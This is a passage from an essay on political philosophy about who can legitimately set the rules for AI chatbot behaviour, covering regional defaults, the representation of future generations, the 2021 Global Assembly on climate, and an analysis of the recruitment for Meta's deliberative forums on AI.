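The argument so far has assumed that one rule must apply everywhere and that the task is to find the right public for it. Miller thinks this is how most of the literature goes wrong. He argues that a democratic decision's *constituency* (who takes part), *domain* (where and to whom it applies) and *scope* (which issues it covers) ought to match. Bringing more people in is one way to fix a mismatch, but so is shrinking the domain or taking the issue off the agenda. If the United States makes laws that reach people all over the world, the remedy is for it to stop and to cooperate with other states against cross-border crime, not to give the whole world a vote in American elections.

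A developer can reduce the number of people each rule covers by setting separate defaults for each country or region. A forum in Kenya could then help set the rule for Kenya, and Kenyans would not need a say in what a chatbot does for Brazilians. Abizadeh discusses two reasons for having political borders that also apply here. One is subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest unit able to control a matter effectively should decide it, because each person's influence shrinks as the group grows. The other is the protection of minorities. People who would always lose in a large group may form the majority in a smaller one, and then live under rules they can recognise as their own.

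Regional defaults are more useful when regions disagree. The 2023 forum also asked whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their answers, without mentioning permission. In Brazil 65 per cent were in favour and 20 per cent against, while in Germany 32 per cent were in favour and 50 per cent against. If the two countries count equally, a single rule allowing it would suit about 49 per cent of people and a single rule forbidding it about 35 per cent. Allowing it in Brazil and forbidding it in Germany would suit about 58 per cent. Supporters of the proposal to let users interact as they wish outnumbered opponents in all four countries, so defaults that followed the larger side would have been the same everywhere.

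Even so, one Brazilian in five would have a chatbot drawing on their online activity against their wishes. A developer can reduce the domain further by letting each user change the default, as OpenAI already does for settings such as tone. When a choice affects only the person who makes it, this nearly removes the boundary problem, because that person is the whole constituency. The default still matters because many people never look at their settings, but a bad one does far less harm when anyone can change it.

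Regional defaults also have problems. A developer that draws the regions by sales territory has again chosen the public for its own convenience. It must also decide whether a Spaniard in Texas gets the Spanish default or the American one. A government may insist on a default that hides its abuses from its citizens. Participants in 2023 seem to have seen this danger. In each of the four countries, between 61 and 70 per cent thought chatbots should draw on the perspectives of the user's national organisations unless these conflicted with basic human rights or marginalised some groups. Without that condition, support was between 30 and 44 per cent. They wanted local variation within common limits, but those limits would be a worldwide rule, and its makers would still have to say whose view it represents.

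A world demos may not be the only source of authority for a floor of this kind. Miller warns against assuming that only democratically made rules can be legitimate, and mentions international regulation that states negotiate and no public directly controls. States have already agreed on treaties about human rights and biological weapons. A developer that based its floor on these treaties would rely on commitments governments had made through a recognised procedure, and the floor's content would not depend on which countries the developer invited to a forum. However, the treaties bind states and don't cover most of what chatbots do. Democratic theorists would add that some of the governments that signed had little claim to speak for their people.

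Regional defaults work worst when the harm falls outside the user's region. If Brazil's default lets users make pictures of real people and Kenya's does not, a user in São Paulo can still make one of a schoolteacher in Kenya. The developer could apply the rule of the country where the person in the picture lives, which would leave the decision to people who share her risk. But the chatbot usually could not determine where she lives. Unless Brazil and Kenya agreed on a rule, the developer would have to choose one for both countries, and would again be deciding whose public counts.

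## Whether anyone can decide for future people

The Kenyan schoolteacher had no say in the rule on pictures, but an organiser could have found her and asked her opinion, which nobody can do with a girl who will be born in Nairobi in 2040. No forum can draw her name from a list, she cannot accept or refuse a rule, and by the time she is old enough to object, the people who made it may have retired or died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that living people can narrow the choices of remote future people, who can do nothing to them in return. *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) concludes that future generations can neither authorize their political representatives nor hold them to account.

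The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a large policy affects which people will be born, because it changes who meets whom and when they have children. If the living adopt a policy that uses up the world's energy, the people who later suffer cannot complain that it made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

One common answer gives rights to future people as a class, whoever they turn out to be. That may explain how living people can wrong future people, but it doesn't help anyone represent them. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, notes that political representation ordinarily assumes identifiable constituents, and a class with no members yet cannot appoint or dismiss an agent.

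The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks democrats need not worry about deciding for future people. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, he argues that we cannot affect people several generations away, apart from those whom our ordinary concern for close descendants already covers, so the all-affected principle doesn't require their participation. Even if he is right, he leaves out the people who matter most for AI rules. A rulebook written in 2026 is more likely to affect people born in the 2030s than people born in the 2200s, and those born in the 2030s will live alongside many of its writers.

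### Trustees of self-government

Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, thinks democracies are biased towards the present because voters prefer benefits they will get soon and politicians want results before they leave office. His remedy is *democratic trusteeship*, in which the living act as trustees of the democratic process itself. They only have to make sure that people in 2100 can still decide things together, with enough information and working institutions to do it competently, so they need not guess what those people will want.

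He offers two versions. Under the less demanding one, adapted from John Locke's theory of property, each generation should leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. Under the other, each generation should give its successors as much control as it can without starting to lose control over its own decisions.

The less demanding version works badly for AI behaviour rules. Today's users have almost no control over a developer's rulebook, so a company could leave the users of 2050 with just as little and still meet the standard. The stronger version demands much more. If the company bound itself to share control with later users, today's users would lose almost nothing, since they have so little control now. The company's staff would lose some control, but Thompson's limit doesn't cover a firm's managers, because it protects citizens as a generation.

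Thompson wants an independent body to act as the trustees, and he prefers a citizens' assembly to a commission of experts because ordinary people can more plausibly represent the ordinary people of the future. The assembly could temporarily halt a law that damaged later generations' ability to govern themselves, subject to court review, or require the government to publish a "posterity impact statement" defending it. He also thinks national borders matter less the further ahead one looks, since a country's citizens in 2150 may descend from people who now live elsewhere. A forum of Americans then has no better claim to speak for distant generations than a forum of Kenyans, which is a point in favour of a worldwide forum.

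None of this gives the trustees a mandate from future people. Thompson accepts that future people cannot hold anyone to account, and proposes holding trustees to the requirements of their role instead. That may make them behave well, but living people will write those requirements and judge whether the trustees have met them.

### Reserved seats and advocates

Other theorists would put representatives of future people into parliament. Andrew Dobson proposed letting members of groups committed to environmental sustainability elect them, in addition to casting their ordinary votes. Kristian Ekeli objected that such groups don't cover all the important interests of future people. He would give every citizen a second vote, for special representatives who could delay legislation. Thompson rejects Dobson's scheme because it gives some citizens two votes and others one, and Ekeli's because the government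 would have to decide which parties really serve future people. Another objection is that the number of seats would be arbitrary in both schemes, since it can't be proportional to a population that doesn't exist.

A sampled forum that reserved seats for future people would have the same problem with numbers. If seats followed population, future people might take nearly all of them. If the organisers reserved ten seats in a hundred, they would be choosing how much influence future people had. A deliberative poll cannot correct for this by weighting, as it can for a living minority, because future people have no true share to weight towards.

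The choice of people to fill the seats may be less arbitrary. Hyams (2022) argues in *Who should represent future generations in climate planning* that a representative is legitimate if we could reasonably expect future generations to accept them. Having experience like that of future people and being motivated to act for them both count towards this. In climate planning, that favours communities already suffering from climate change. For chatbots, it might favour people who already depend on an AI system for medical advice or schooling, if later generations are likely to do the same.

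This is the best available substitute for authorization because it gives reasons for choosing one advocate over another. But it is still hypothetical acceptance, which doesn't authorize an advocate any more than it authorizes a forum. We can only make an informed guess about what the unborn would accept, but Meta has less excuse for guessing about Brazilians because it could ask them.

Several countries have tried advocates outside the legislature. Wales has a Commissioner for Future Generations, and Israel had a similar commission but later abandoned it, a decision future Israelis could not object to. Lawrence and Reder (2025) want proxies of this kind at the international level too. The political scientist Michael Rose compares existing ones in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (2024), starting from a mild form of the all-affected principle, under which decision-makers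 should *consider* the interests of everyone affected. A good commissioner can meet that standard, but no commissioner can meet a stronger one that requires affected people to have a say. Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, accordingly concludes that future persons cannot be politically represented, although the living can still take their interests into account.

### Speaking as a later generation

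The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues in Japan have tested whether people decide differently when someone speaks for the future. They call their approach Future Design. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) describes the first experiment, in which 180 students formed 60 groups of three, arranged in twelve chains of five. Each group stood for one generation.

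Each of five groups in a chain had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to split the one it took. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Taking A cut both options by 900 yen for every later group, while taking B left them unchanged. If all five groups took A, they would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, or 9,000 in total. If all took B, they would receive 13,500 in total. But each group earned more for itself by taking A.

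In seven of the chains, one member of every group had instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This "imaginary future" member still drew a share of the present group's money. The sustainable option, B, won in 21 of these 35 groups (60 per cent), compared with 7 of the 25 groups without such a member (28 per cent). The other members were also more likely to back B. Of those whose final position the researchers could establish, 36 of 67 did so, compared with 21 of 75 in the ordinary groups.

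The effect may be smaller than it looks. Each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 choices were not independent. Among the twelve groups that went first and had nobody to copy, five of the seven with an imaginary future member chose B, compared with one of the five without. This difference is in the same direction, but twelve groups are too few to show much. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students taking instructions from professors may have been especially willing to play the role.

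This result is evidence against Vlerick's argument that people without a seat to defend will take the long view. The students faced no election, yet without a spokesman for the future, 18 of 25 groups took the larger sum. Forum members discussing chatbots may do better, because they would have far longer than ten minutes and would not usually be dividing cash among themselves. Still, choosing them by lottery gives them no particular reason to care about people in 2060, though it does free them from having to win votes.

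The advocates were not reliable either. Of the 33 whose final position is known, ten supported A, the option that was worse for the people they were speaking for. Those people had not chosen their advocates and could not replace them.

Later results depend heavily on the procedure. *Future design* (Saijo 2025) reviews a decade of this work. In Dhaka, adding an imaginary future member made no difference, and groups chose the sustainable option about 30 per cent of the time with or without one. The researchers then had all three members act as the next generation and state what it would want, before returning to the present and choosing again. Support for the sustainable option rose above 80 per cent. In Nepal, 64 per cent of participants chose the sustainable option in the ordinary game, and 85 per cent did when the researchers recorded the reasons for each decision and passed them on to later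 groups.

Outside the laboratory, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 950 people in Taiwan for *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*. Imagining being a member of a future generation made respondents 11 per cent more likely to choose a carbon tax. Their answers had no effect on their actual taxes, and Kuo and colleagues mention another study in which the exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

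These experiments are good evidence that asking people to speak for the future can change what a group decides, but much weaker evidence that the group then decides what future people would want. In the game, everybody knew that the later groups wanted more money. A person speaking for people in 2060 on whether chatbots may have romances with their users doesn't know what they will want, and may just give her own opinion with more confidence. The jump from 30 to over 80 per cent in Dhaka is also a concern because it shows how much the view attributed to future people can depend on the exercise a convenor picks, although the researchers may have found the right technique.

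The technique also interferes with the main use of a deliberative poll, which is to estimate what the living public would think after deliberating. If organisers tell a third of the participants to argue for later generations, the final percentages no longer provide that estimate. Organisers could run ordinary and future-minded groups separately and report both results. Whoever makes the rule would then have to explain which result they followed.

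In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba had some residents plan for 2060 from the standpoint of the present, while others put on festival coats and planned as people living in that year. Saijo accepts that random selection cannot supply members of a generation that does not exist, and that relying on volunteers does not make the result legitimate. The final choice stayed with residents of 2015, who voted on specific proposals that fitted the town's strategy. The town did not adopt the imaginary future residents' vision wholesale.

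### Rules that later people can undo

Since nobody can get permission from future people, the living should be careful about what they make permanent. How careful they should be depends on the rule. A chatbot's default tone of voice calls for less care than a rule against playing a user's lover. But even that rule will not affect someone born in 2040 if the developer adopts it this year and drops it next year.

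A rule can burden future people even after the developer deletes it, if its effects last. Thompson argues that democracies depend on customs and informal norms as well as laws, that these develop slowly, and that citizens who lose confidence in their form of government may never regain it. He was writing about politics in general, but if a rule about which sources a chatbot uses for political questions changed which institutions people trusted, restoring the old wording would not bring back that trust. A developer that used one model's answers to train the next might similarly pass a rule on to systems whose makers had never considered it. A forum asked to approve such a rule should hear evidence on whether either effect is large.

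So the developer owes later people more than a promise to review its rulebook. Between two rules that are otherwise about equally good, it should choose the one whose effects later people could more easily undo. It should also keep a record of its reasons, as the researchers did in Nepal, so that its successors know what they would be undoing. It could also use Thompson's impact statement to explain, before adopting a rule with lasting effects, why a less binding one would not do.

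Easy reversal is not always good for future people, though, because staff who can change any rule next year can also drop a safeguard. Thompson allows constraints on majorities that keep later majorities able to make informed decisions. A lasting ban on helping anyone falsify election results would pass this test because it protects later people's means of changing the other rules, but a lasting decision about chatbot romance would fail it.

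People alive today also cannot escape responsibility by leaving a matter undecided. If a chatbot changes people's habits while its developer waits for a better forum, the next generation still inherits those habits.

### Every law binds successors

Defenders of forums may reply that parliaments already bind people who are not yet born whenever they build a motorway or sign a treaty, and that Americans still live under a constitution drafted in 1787. Thomas Jefferson thought this was wrong and suggested that laws should lapse after about nineteen years, but few countries have done this. Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, argues that full self-determination for future generations is impossible, and that the demand for it contradicts itself, because we will always affect them. He recommends "reflective paternalism",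 which means accepting that we make choices for later people and making them with care.

Legislatures also make rules for living and future people who haven't consented, so the lack of consent does not disqualify forums in particular. But a forum can't claim special authority over the future just because its members imagined themselves there.

Parliaments, companies and sampled forums can all make rules that affect future people, but they differ in who inherits the power to change those rules. Later generations inherit the parliament along with its laws. Americans born in 2040 will be able to vote for a Congress that repeals a statute of 2026, and even the constitution has a procedure for amendment. A company's next managers inherit its rulebook and can revise it. A forum that met once in 2026 leaves only a report, with no continuing body that can revise its decisions.

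A forum could recommend giving users power over the rules, for example through a permanent council that could reopen any of them. If the company agreed, a girl born in 2040 would still not have consented to the rules of 2026, but she could help change them as an adult in 2058.

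## What the 2021 Global Assembly on climate achieved

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which met online in the autumn of 2021, is the closest anyone has come to convening a forum for all of humanity. It was a citizens' assembly of 100 people, much like the one Dryzek and colleagues had proposed ten years earlier. Its civil society organisers wanted to bring ordinary people's views to COP26, that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow.

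A national citizens' assembly usually gets its question from a president or parliament, which then decides how to respond, but nobody commissioned the Global Assembly. Two of its organisers, Mellier and Wilson, explain in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023) that this was partly deliberate, because they wanted a body that no one could unduly influence. They also thought there was nobody to ask for a commission, since no one is in charge of global governance.

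*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest account of how the assembly went. The evaluators describe themselves as external because none of them helped to design the assembly or made decisions for it. But Nicole Curato, the lead author, chaired a committee that advised the organisers, and her research centre at the University of Canberra was a founding partner. The evaluators surveyed members, observed sessions and interviewed 48 people, concentrating on members from disadvantaged backgrounds, so their findings may overstate how hard taking part was for the average member. The findings are critical enough that these ties to the organisers do not seem to have softened them much.

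### How the organisers found 100 people

In July 2021, an algorithm picked 100 random points on the world map to decide where members would come from, giving densely populated areas a higher chance. China and India received 18 points each, the United States five and Brazil three. Mexico, Japan and Kenya received none. Neither did Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places climate change affects most. The 49 countries and territories with at least one point hold about 78 per cent of the world's people, going by the population shares that Curato and colleagues list. A draw of 100 was bound to miss many countries, but Curato and colleagues suggest that a future assembly could make sure to include the worst-affected places.

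The organisers recruited a local organisation, called a community host, near each point to find several candidates. The hosts produced a pool of 675 people. A second lottery then chose one person per point so that the group matched the world's population by gender, age, education and opinion on climate change. The match was good. Half the members were women, 17 were 60 or older (the target was 18), and 32 did not think climate change was a global crisis (the target was 33). But people who had stayed in education until at least age 20 held 21 seats (the target was 16).

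Both lotteries were random, but the recruitment between them often was not. The organisers had told hosts to knock on doors or approach strangers, and to choose people at least two degrees of separation from themselves. Many hosts couldn't do this because their area was under COVID-19 lockdown, approaching strangers was dangerous, or an authoritarian government made it hard to recruit strangers for a political event. These hosts turned to people they knew, and the evaluators met members who had worked with their host or called the host a friend.

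Anyone whom no host knew or could reach had no chance of a seat. This weakens the argument that a lottery treats everyone equally, and it means the usual margin of error for a random sample does not apply. Matching the group on age and education doesn't correct the problem, because people who know someone at a civil-society organisation may differ from their neighbours in ways the organisers did not measure. Curato and colleagues also offer a more charitable reading, that the idea of an impersonal lottery is at fault because everyone knows everyone in a close-knit community. This is a good reason not to blame the hosts, but the people they missed still had no chance of selection.

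### Sixty-eight hours online

The members met for 68 hours over 20 sessions between 7 October and 18 December. Most of the discussion took place in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker, and everyone came together on Saturdays. Some sources say there were 100 members and others say 98. The Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* explains that 100 people started and 98 finished, since one left after the opening session and another at the end of October.

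At least 13 languages were in use, and 64 per cent of members needed an interpreter. English was the common language, so members who spoke it heard the experts and facilitators directly, while the others relied on their host, or someone the host had found, to interpret. The quality of interpretation varied widely. One evaluator watched members speak at length and interpreters reduce what they had said to a single sentence. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed an interpreter giving opinions that the speaker had not expressed.

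Most of the members the evaluators interviewed also had trouble with their internet connection. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to join her host and interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Every member received 600 dollars, which some spent on equipment or on finding a safe place to log in. Many people could not have joined without the hosts. The hosts also had a lot of power, because the same organisation might have found a member, explained the material to her, interpreted what she said and paid her.

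A Knowledge and Wisdom Committee of nine experts oversaw what members learned. It wrote the information booklet and chose the early speakers. *The Core Assembly process*, by the Global Assembly, says the committee also chose the question, which was how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. The organisers' Facilitation Guide says only that the committee informed the choice.

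Anyone else could hold a community assembly with the same materials. According to Mellier and Wilson, more than 400 organisations registered to run one, and 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part. These events widened participation, but people chose for themselves whether to attend, and the organisers admit that there is still no clear way to combine the results.

### The People's Declaration

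The assembly's main product was the People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. Members approved a first version on 30 October, after 12 of their 20 sessions, and presented it at the climate conference in Glasgow two days later. They then followed the conference, discussed its outcome and revised the text. They approved the final version on 18 December, five weeks after the negotiations had ended.

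The Declaration asks for citizens to have a part in enforcing the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. According to *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025), the Declaration also objects to unequal power between countries in climate negotiations, treats climate change as a threat to human rights, and calls for ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature, to be made a crime.

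Members had only partial control over the wording. Notetakers recorded what they said in 20 groups, and a team of four editors and a coordinator merged similar comments into draft statements. The groups commented on the drafts, the editors revised them, and members voted on each statement. A statement needed only a simple majority to pass, whereas many citizens' assemblies require three-quarters. If a statement failed, the editors were to redraft it to address the objections. The Global Assembly reports that every statement passed in the first round.

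That record might show that the editors had listened well, but it could also mean that the statements were too general for many people to oppose. The call to outlaw ecocide suggests that the statements' generality was at least partly responsible. The evaluators rank ecocide among the topics members discussed most substantially, yet the groups mainly justified the call by appealing to principles such as fairness and did not look closely at how such a law would work or whether it would be effective. The only expert testimony on ecocide that Curato and colleagues list came from Jojo Mehta, who directs the campaign group Stop Ecocide.

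### More learning than deliberation

Curato and colleagues found that the assembly was better at teaching its members than at getting them to reason together. Members compared it to a classroom, with the facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates. Most experts recorded their talks in advance, so members could rarely question them. One facilitator felt that members often just reworded the text they had been given, whatever the question.

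Politeness also limited the discussion. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal power plant on the island where they lived, but kept quiet for fear of offending a Chinese member of the group. A global assembly could have brought this kind of conflict into the open, since the two would probably never have met otherwise.

The range of opinion was narrow too. Members called for faster and fairer action, and some blamed rich countries for the damage, but hardly anyone questioned whether economic growth was compatible with a safe climate. They said little about adapting to climate change, although many came from countries that badly need to adapt. Nobody denied climate change in the discussions the evaluators studied, even though 32 members had told recruiters it was not a global crisis. Some of those 32 may have had no firm view, since several members told the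 evaluators they had known too little to answer the recruiters' question properly.

The evaluators think the committee's choices partly explain what was missing. The committee concentrated on what could be done within five years, which left little room for ideas such as "degrowth", the deliberate shrinking of rich economies. This is plausible, but a truly random sample of the world's people might also have had little interest in degrowth. Curato and colleagues compared the members' arguments with those in academic and public debate, and a position common among scholars and activists can be rare among everyone else.

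In the foreword to the evaluation, Dryzek warns against judging the assembly only by an ideal. He compares it with the consultations the UN held before adopting its development goals in 2015, and he considers those consultations haphazard and largely without consequence. The assembly did well by that comparison. People from 49 countries worked on one text for about eight weeks, and a third of them had left school before the age of 12 or never attended. Of those who answered the evaluators' survey, 97 per cent found the experience very or quite valuable.

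### What the members hoped for and what happened

Before the climate conference in Glasgow, the organisers described the assembly on their website as a way "to influence COP 26". Afterwards they more often called it a pilot, meant to prove that a global assembly was possible. They later admitted that they had made members too optimistic about its role at the conference. The share of members who expected the assembly to make "a lot of" or "considerable" difference fell from about 70 per cent at the start to just over half after the conference.

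By contrast, Mellier and Wilson report that the share of members who felt they had "a great deal of influence" in addressing the crisis rose by 17.6 percentage points. The two results are compatible, because a person can become more willing to act locally and less hopeful about diplomats. Some members did become local campaigners, and one changed careers to work for an environmental organisation.

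The assembly received a lot of praise in Glasgow. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Alok Sharma, the conference's president, endorsed it. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, spoke at the launch of the Declaration, and the organisers got speaking slots at five events in the area for accredited delegates. But neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed the recommendations, and national delegations seldom mentioned them. The evaluators found 56 English-language online articles about the assembly, 84 per cent of which focused on the assembly itself rather than on its members' conclusions about the climate.

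Conway-Lamb and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier evaluation, explain this result through *coupling*. Two institutions are coupled when each considers the other's reasons and proposals and may adjust its own position. If the coupling is too tight, the forum becomes part of the institution and can no longer criticise it. If there is no coupling, the institution can ignore the forum. The theorists who developed the idea favour loose coupling, in which each side stays independent but has to take the other seriously. Members should also hear officials' objections, so that they can respond and improve their proposals.

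Conway-Lamb and colleagues conclude that the 2021 Global Assembly had almost no link to the UN climate conference, and that what link there was ran in one direction. The organisers spoke of "docking" with the conference, but in practice they presented an interim draft at side events and hoped that negotiators would pick it up. Representatives of the UN climate convention and of the British and Scottish governments sat on an advisory board, but this gave the assembly's members little contact with the negotiators.

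### Lack of a mandate or lack of time

The assembly failed to influence the conference partly because of logistics. Funding arrived late, so the organisers were still working out how to reach the negotiators while the assembly was running. They were specialists in public participation and knew few people in climate diplomacy. They also launched the Declaration on the conference's first day, after the months in which governments settled much of their position. A better-prepared assembly could have reported in the spring, on a question that was on the conference's agenda.

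The Assembly also failed partly because it had no mandate, meaning a formal commission from a body with power over the matter. With more time and money, the organisers could have made the Declaration more useful and better known, but governments could still have ignored it without giving reasons. A mandate could have obliged someone to reply, but it would not have made governments agree, and a reply to such a general text might have been just as general.

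The two causes are also hard to separate, because the wish for independence produced some of the practical problems. The organisers chose not to seek formal endorsement from the UN climate convention, partly so that nobody would hand the members fixed questions. The members were instead given a very broad question, and they gave broad answers. The organisers also debated whether to prompt a discussion of coal, which they expected to be a major issue in Glasgow, but decided against it for fear of steering the members. They worried less about the committee's influence over the booklet and speakers, which probably steered the discussion more than a question about coal would have.

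The organisers may not have been able to get a mandate. One recalled that institutions were reluctant to endorse a project that had not yet taken place. Other organisers assumed from the start that governments would ignore the recommendations, and saw the assembly as a way to build public pressure. So the case does not clearly show how much a mandate would have added. At most, it shows that a well-publicised assembly, praised by the head of the UN but with no one obliged to respond to it, had little visible effect on policy.

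The 2021 assembly is even weaker evidence on whether such a forum could rightfully decide for others. It doesn't refute Landemore's view that a world assembly could have that authority, because nobody gave this assembly anything to decide. The organisers claimed little authority for individual members, writing in the Facilitation Guide that members "represented only themselves" but together came close to a sample of humanity. Coupling would not have settled whether the assembly had a right to decide, since it concerns influence, and a lobbyist can have plenty of influence without that right.

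### The successors

The Iswe Foundation, where Mellier and Wilson work, has since tried to make the assembly permanent. In 2024, it launched a new version with about 40 partner organisations. According to its press release, Brazil's government planned to place the assembly "at the heart of COP30", the 2025 conference in Belém (Democracy Without Borders, *Global Citizens' Assembly for People and Planet*, 2024).

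At that conference, the Brazilian presidency launched a "Citizens' Track" to bring the public into climate talks. Iswe Foundation's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* gives a target of more than 100,000 participants in 30 countries in the first cycle and a million by 2028. The Global Commons Alliance's annual report on COP30 also describes a formal launch and includes a permanent citizens' assembly in the track. Before the conference, the organisers announced in the Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead* that Brazil would invite the permanent assembly to report back at the mid-year talks in Bonn and at COP31, the 2026 conference in Antalya.

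A new assembly, the 2026 Global Assembly on Food and Climate, has already met. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, it considered how people should change the way they grow, share and eat food so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. It produced 22 "Calls to Action". Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* quotes the organisers' hope that these and the results of local assemblies will "send a clear signal" to institutions.

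This link is stronger than the 2021 assembly's because a government presiding over the talks has publicly backed it. But the presidency changes with each conference, and Brazil's invitation does not commit the other countries. They act together through decisions like the 56 they adopted by consensus in Belém, according to UN Climate Change's *COP30 Presidency releases Executive Report and outlines next steps* (2026). There is no sign so far that they have agreed to receive or answer a citizens' assembly's recommendations. In Belém, the organisers were still inviting people to another *People in the Lead* event to imagine a future in which citizens' power became part of the process.

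### Climate rules and AI rules

The Global Citizens' Assembly, the successor body, names AI governance in *Where everyone on Earth can take part* as one of the issues it may take up next. Its experience with climate would apply only partly to AI, because climate rules are implemented by states and rules for AI behaviour mostly by companies.

Nearly 200 governments have to accept a recommendation on coal, then pass and enforce laws. A recommendation on whether a chatbot may make pictures of real people needs the agreement of one developer, whose staff could add it to the rulebook and apply it in every country where the product is sold. An AI forum's answer to a precise question could therefore take effect within months. An AI forum could also more easily avoid the Global Assembly's broad question and late timing, since the developer could say in advance which rules it was about to revise.

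A mandate would also be easier to get from a company, but it would carry less authority. The countries in the climate convention could give an assembly they commissioned some of their authority over their own citizens, however weak that is in countries without free elections. A developer has only its freedom to design its product. The Global Assembly kept its independence but governments could ignore it, whereas a forum that a developer funds and sets questions for is more likely to become too tightly coupled to the developer.

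One developer's rule also covers only that developer's systems. If the forum persuades the developer to refuse requests for pictures of real people, a user who wants them can go to a competitor, and the schoolteacher in Kenya is no safer. Governments would have to impose any rule that covered every developer, and an assembly that proposed one would again have to persuade states that had never agreed to respond to it.

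## What companies have done with the results of AI forums

Uptake is what a convenor or another authority does with a forum's result. It is simpler to test with company forums than with a climate conference, because a developer can act on the result without waiting for governments. Meta has the longest record. Anthropic and OpenAI have collected the public's views in ways that involved less discussion among participants but were more closely linked to a written set of rules.

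### Six forums in four years

Meta started with a small pilot on climate misinformation in 2022. Later that year it held a much larger forum on bullying in the metaverse, the company's shared virtual worlds. The table includes the five forums on Meta's own list and one more on AI glasses.

| Forum | Date | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation | 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
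| Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 2022 | 32 countries | over 6,300 |
| Generative AI (chatbots) | October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| Generative AI (agents) | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| Industry-wide forum on AI agents | November 2025 | India, United States | 503 |
| AI glasses and other wearables | November 2025 | India, United States | 550, of whom 319 in the United States |

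The forums' subjects have followed the industry's products. The 2023 forum was about chatbots. The 2024 forum was about agents because, as Chang and colleagues explain, people had begun to try them. In 2025 Meta asked about AI glasses, which it sells.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened the industry-wide forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. The outsiders who vetted the briefing materials included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, and academics from two Indian institutions. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones, though less wary if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing them.

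The lab's associate director, Alice Siu, promised a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider agenda. In August 2026 the lab's list of forums still ended at 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* announced an invitation-only symposium for July 2026 on what helps or hinders people in adopting AI. The symposium was to produce guidelines for the industry, which could be one way for forum results to influence company practice, although its focus on adoption presupposes that people should adopt the products.

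### Whom the 2023 participants stood for

The 2023 chatbot forum merits close examination because Stanford published its recruitment figures, its control group's answers and the results for every proposal. These data allow a partial check of Chang and colleagues' claim that the weighted results generalise to the population of each of the four countries Meta chose.

The organisers had hoped for 200 participants per country and got nearly twice as many, but the participants made up only about one in eleven of the 16,344 people YouGov interviewed from its opt-in panels. That share slightly understates people's willingness, because the organisers held back 1,502 interested people as controls. If those people had also been invited and had come at the same rate, about 13 per cent of those interviewed would have taken part.

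Weighting can hide how few people a figure is based on. Only 26 of the 336 Brazilian participants had no more than primary schooling, but they make up about 22 per cent of the Brazilian sample in the comparison with the control group, apparently because YouGov's weights raised their share to match the population. If so, each of them counted almost three times. In Spain, only about four participants had no more than primary schooling, but Chang and colleagues report that this group's support for keeping chatbots predictable was 30 to 40 percentage points lower than that of better-educated Spaniards. If one of the four changed their mind, the group's figure could move by 25 points. In Germany, the organisers had no data on education after school, and about 65 per cent of participants held the Abitur, the certificate that qualifies people for university.

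The control group offers a better check, since 1,108 of its members answered both surveys. If participants were typical of interested people, the two groups should have given similar answers at the start. Their answers differed significantly on one of 36 proposals in the United States, two in Spain and three in Brazil. Chance alone would produce about two differences in 36 comparisons, so these results give little reason to think participants were atypical.

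In Germany the groups differed on 13 of the 36 proposals. Most of the gaps were under one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and on each proposal the two groups leaned the same way. The largest gap, 1.1 points, was on whether informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. The controls, who were other interested Germans, gave this 4.8 on average and the participants 3.8. Participants also gave more support to limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, at 8.2 against 7.6. By the second survey the gap on companionship had shrunk to 0.2 points, so it can't have distorted the final result on that proposal much.

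This check covers only the last step of recruitment. The controls, like the participants, had joined a YouGov panel and said they wanted to come. Chang and colleagues do not compare either group with the 10,868 people who were not interested, who may have thought differently about AI. About 60 per cent of participants had already used a chatbot, which seems high for the general public eleven months after ChatGPT's release and suggests that people curious about AI were more likely to volunteer. Non-users were more cautious, so a sample with too many users would lean towards permissive rules.

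The results probably generalise where majorities were large, since only a very unrepresentative sample would show three-quarters support for a view that most people reject. But several proposals ended within a few points of 50 per cent, and for those, recruitment could easily have decided whether a country came out for or against.

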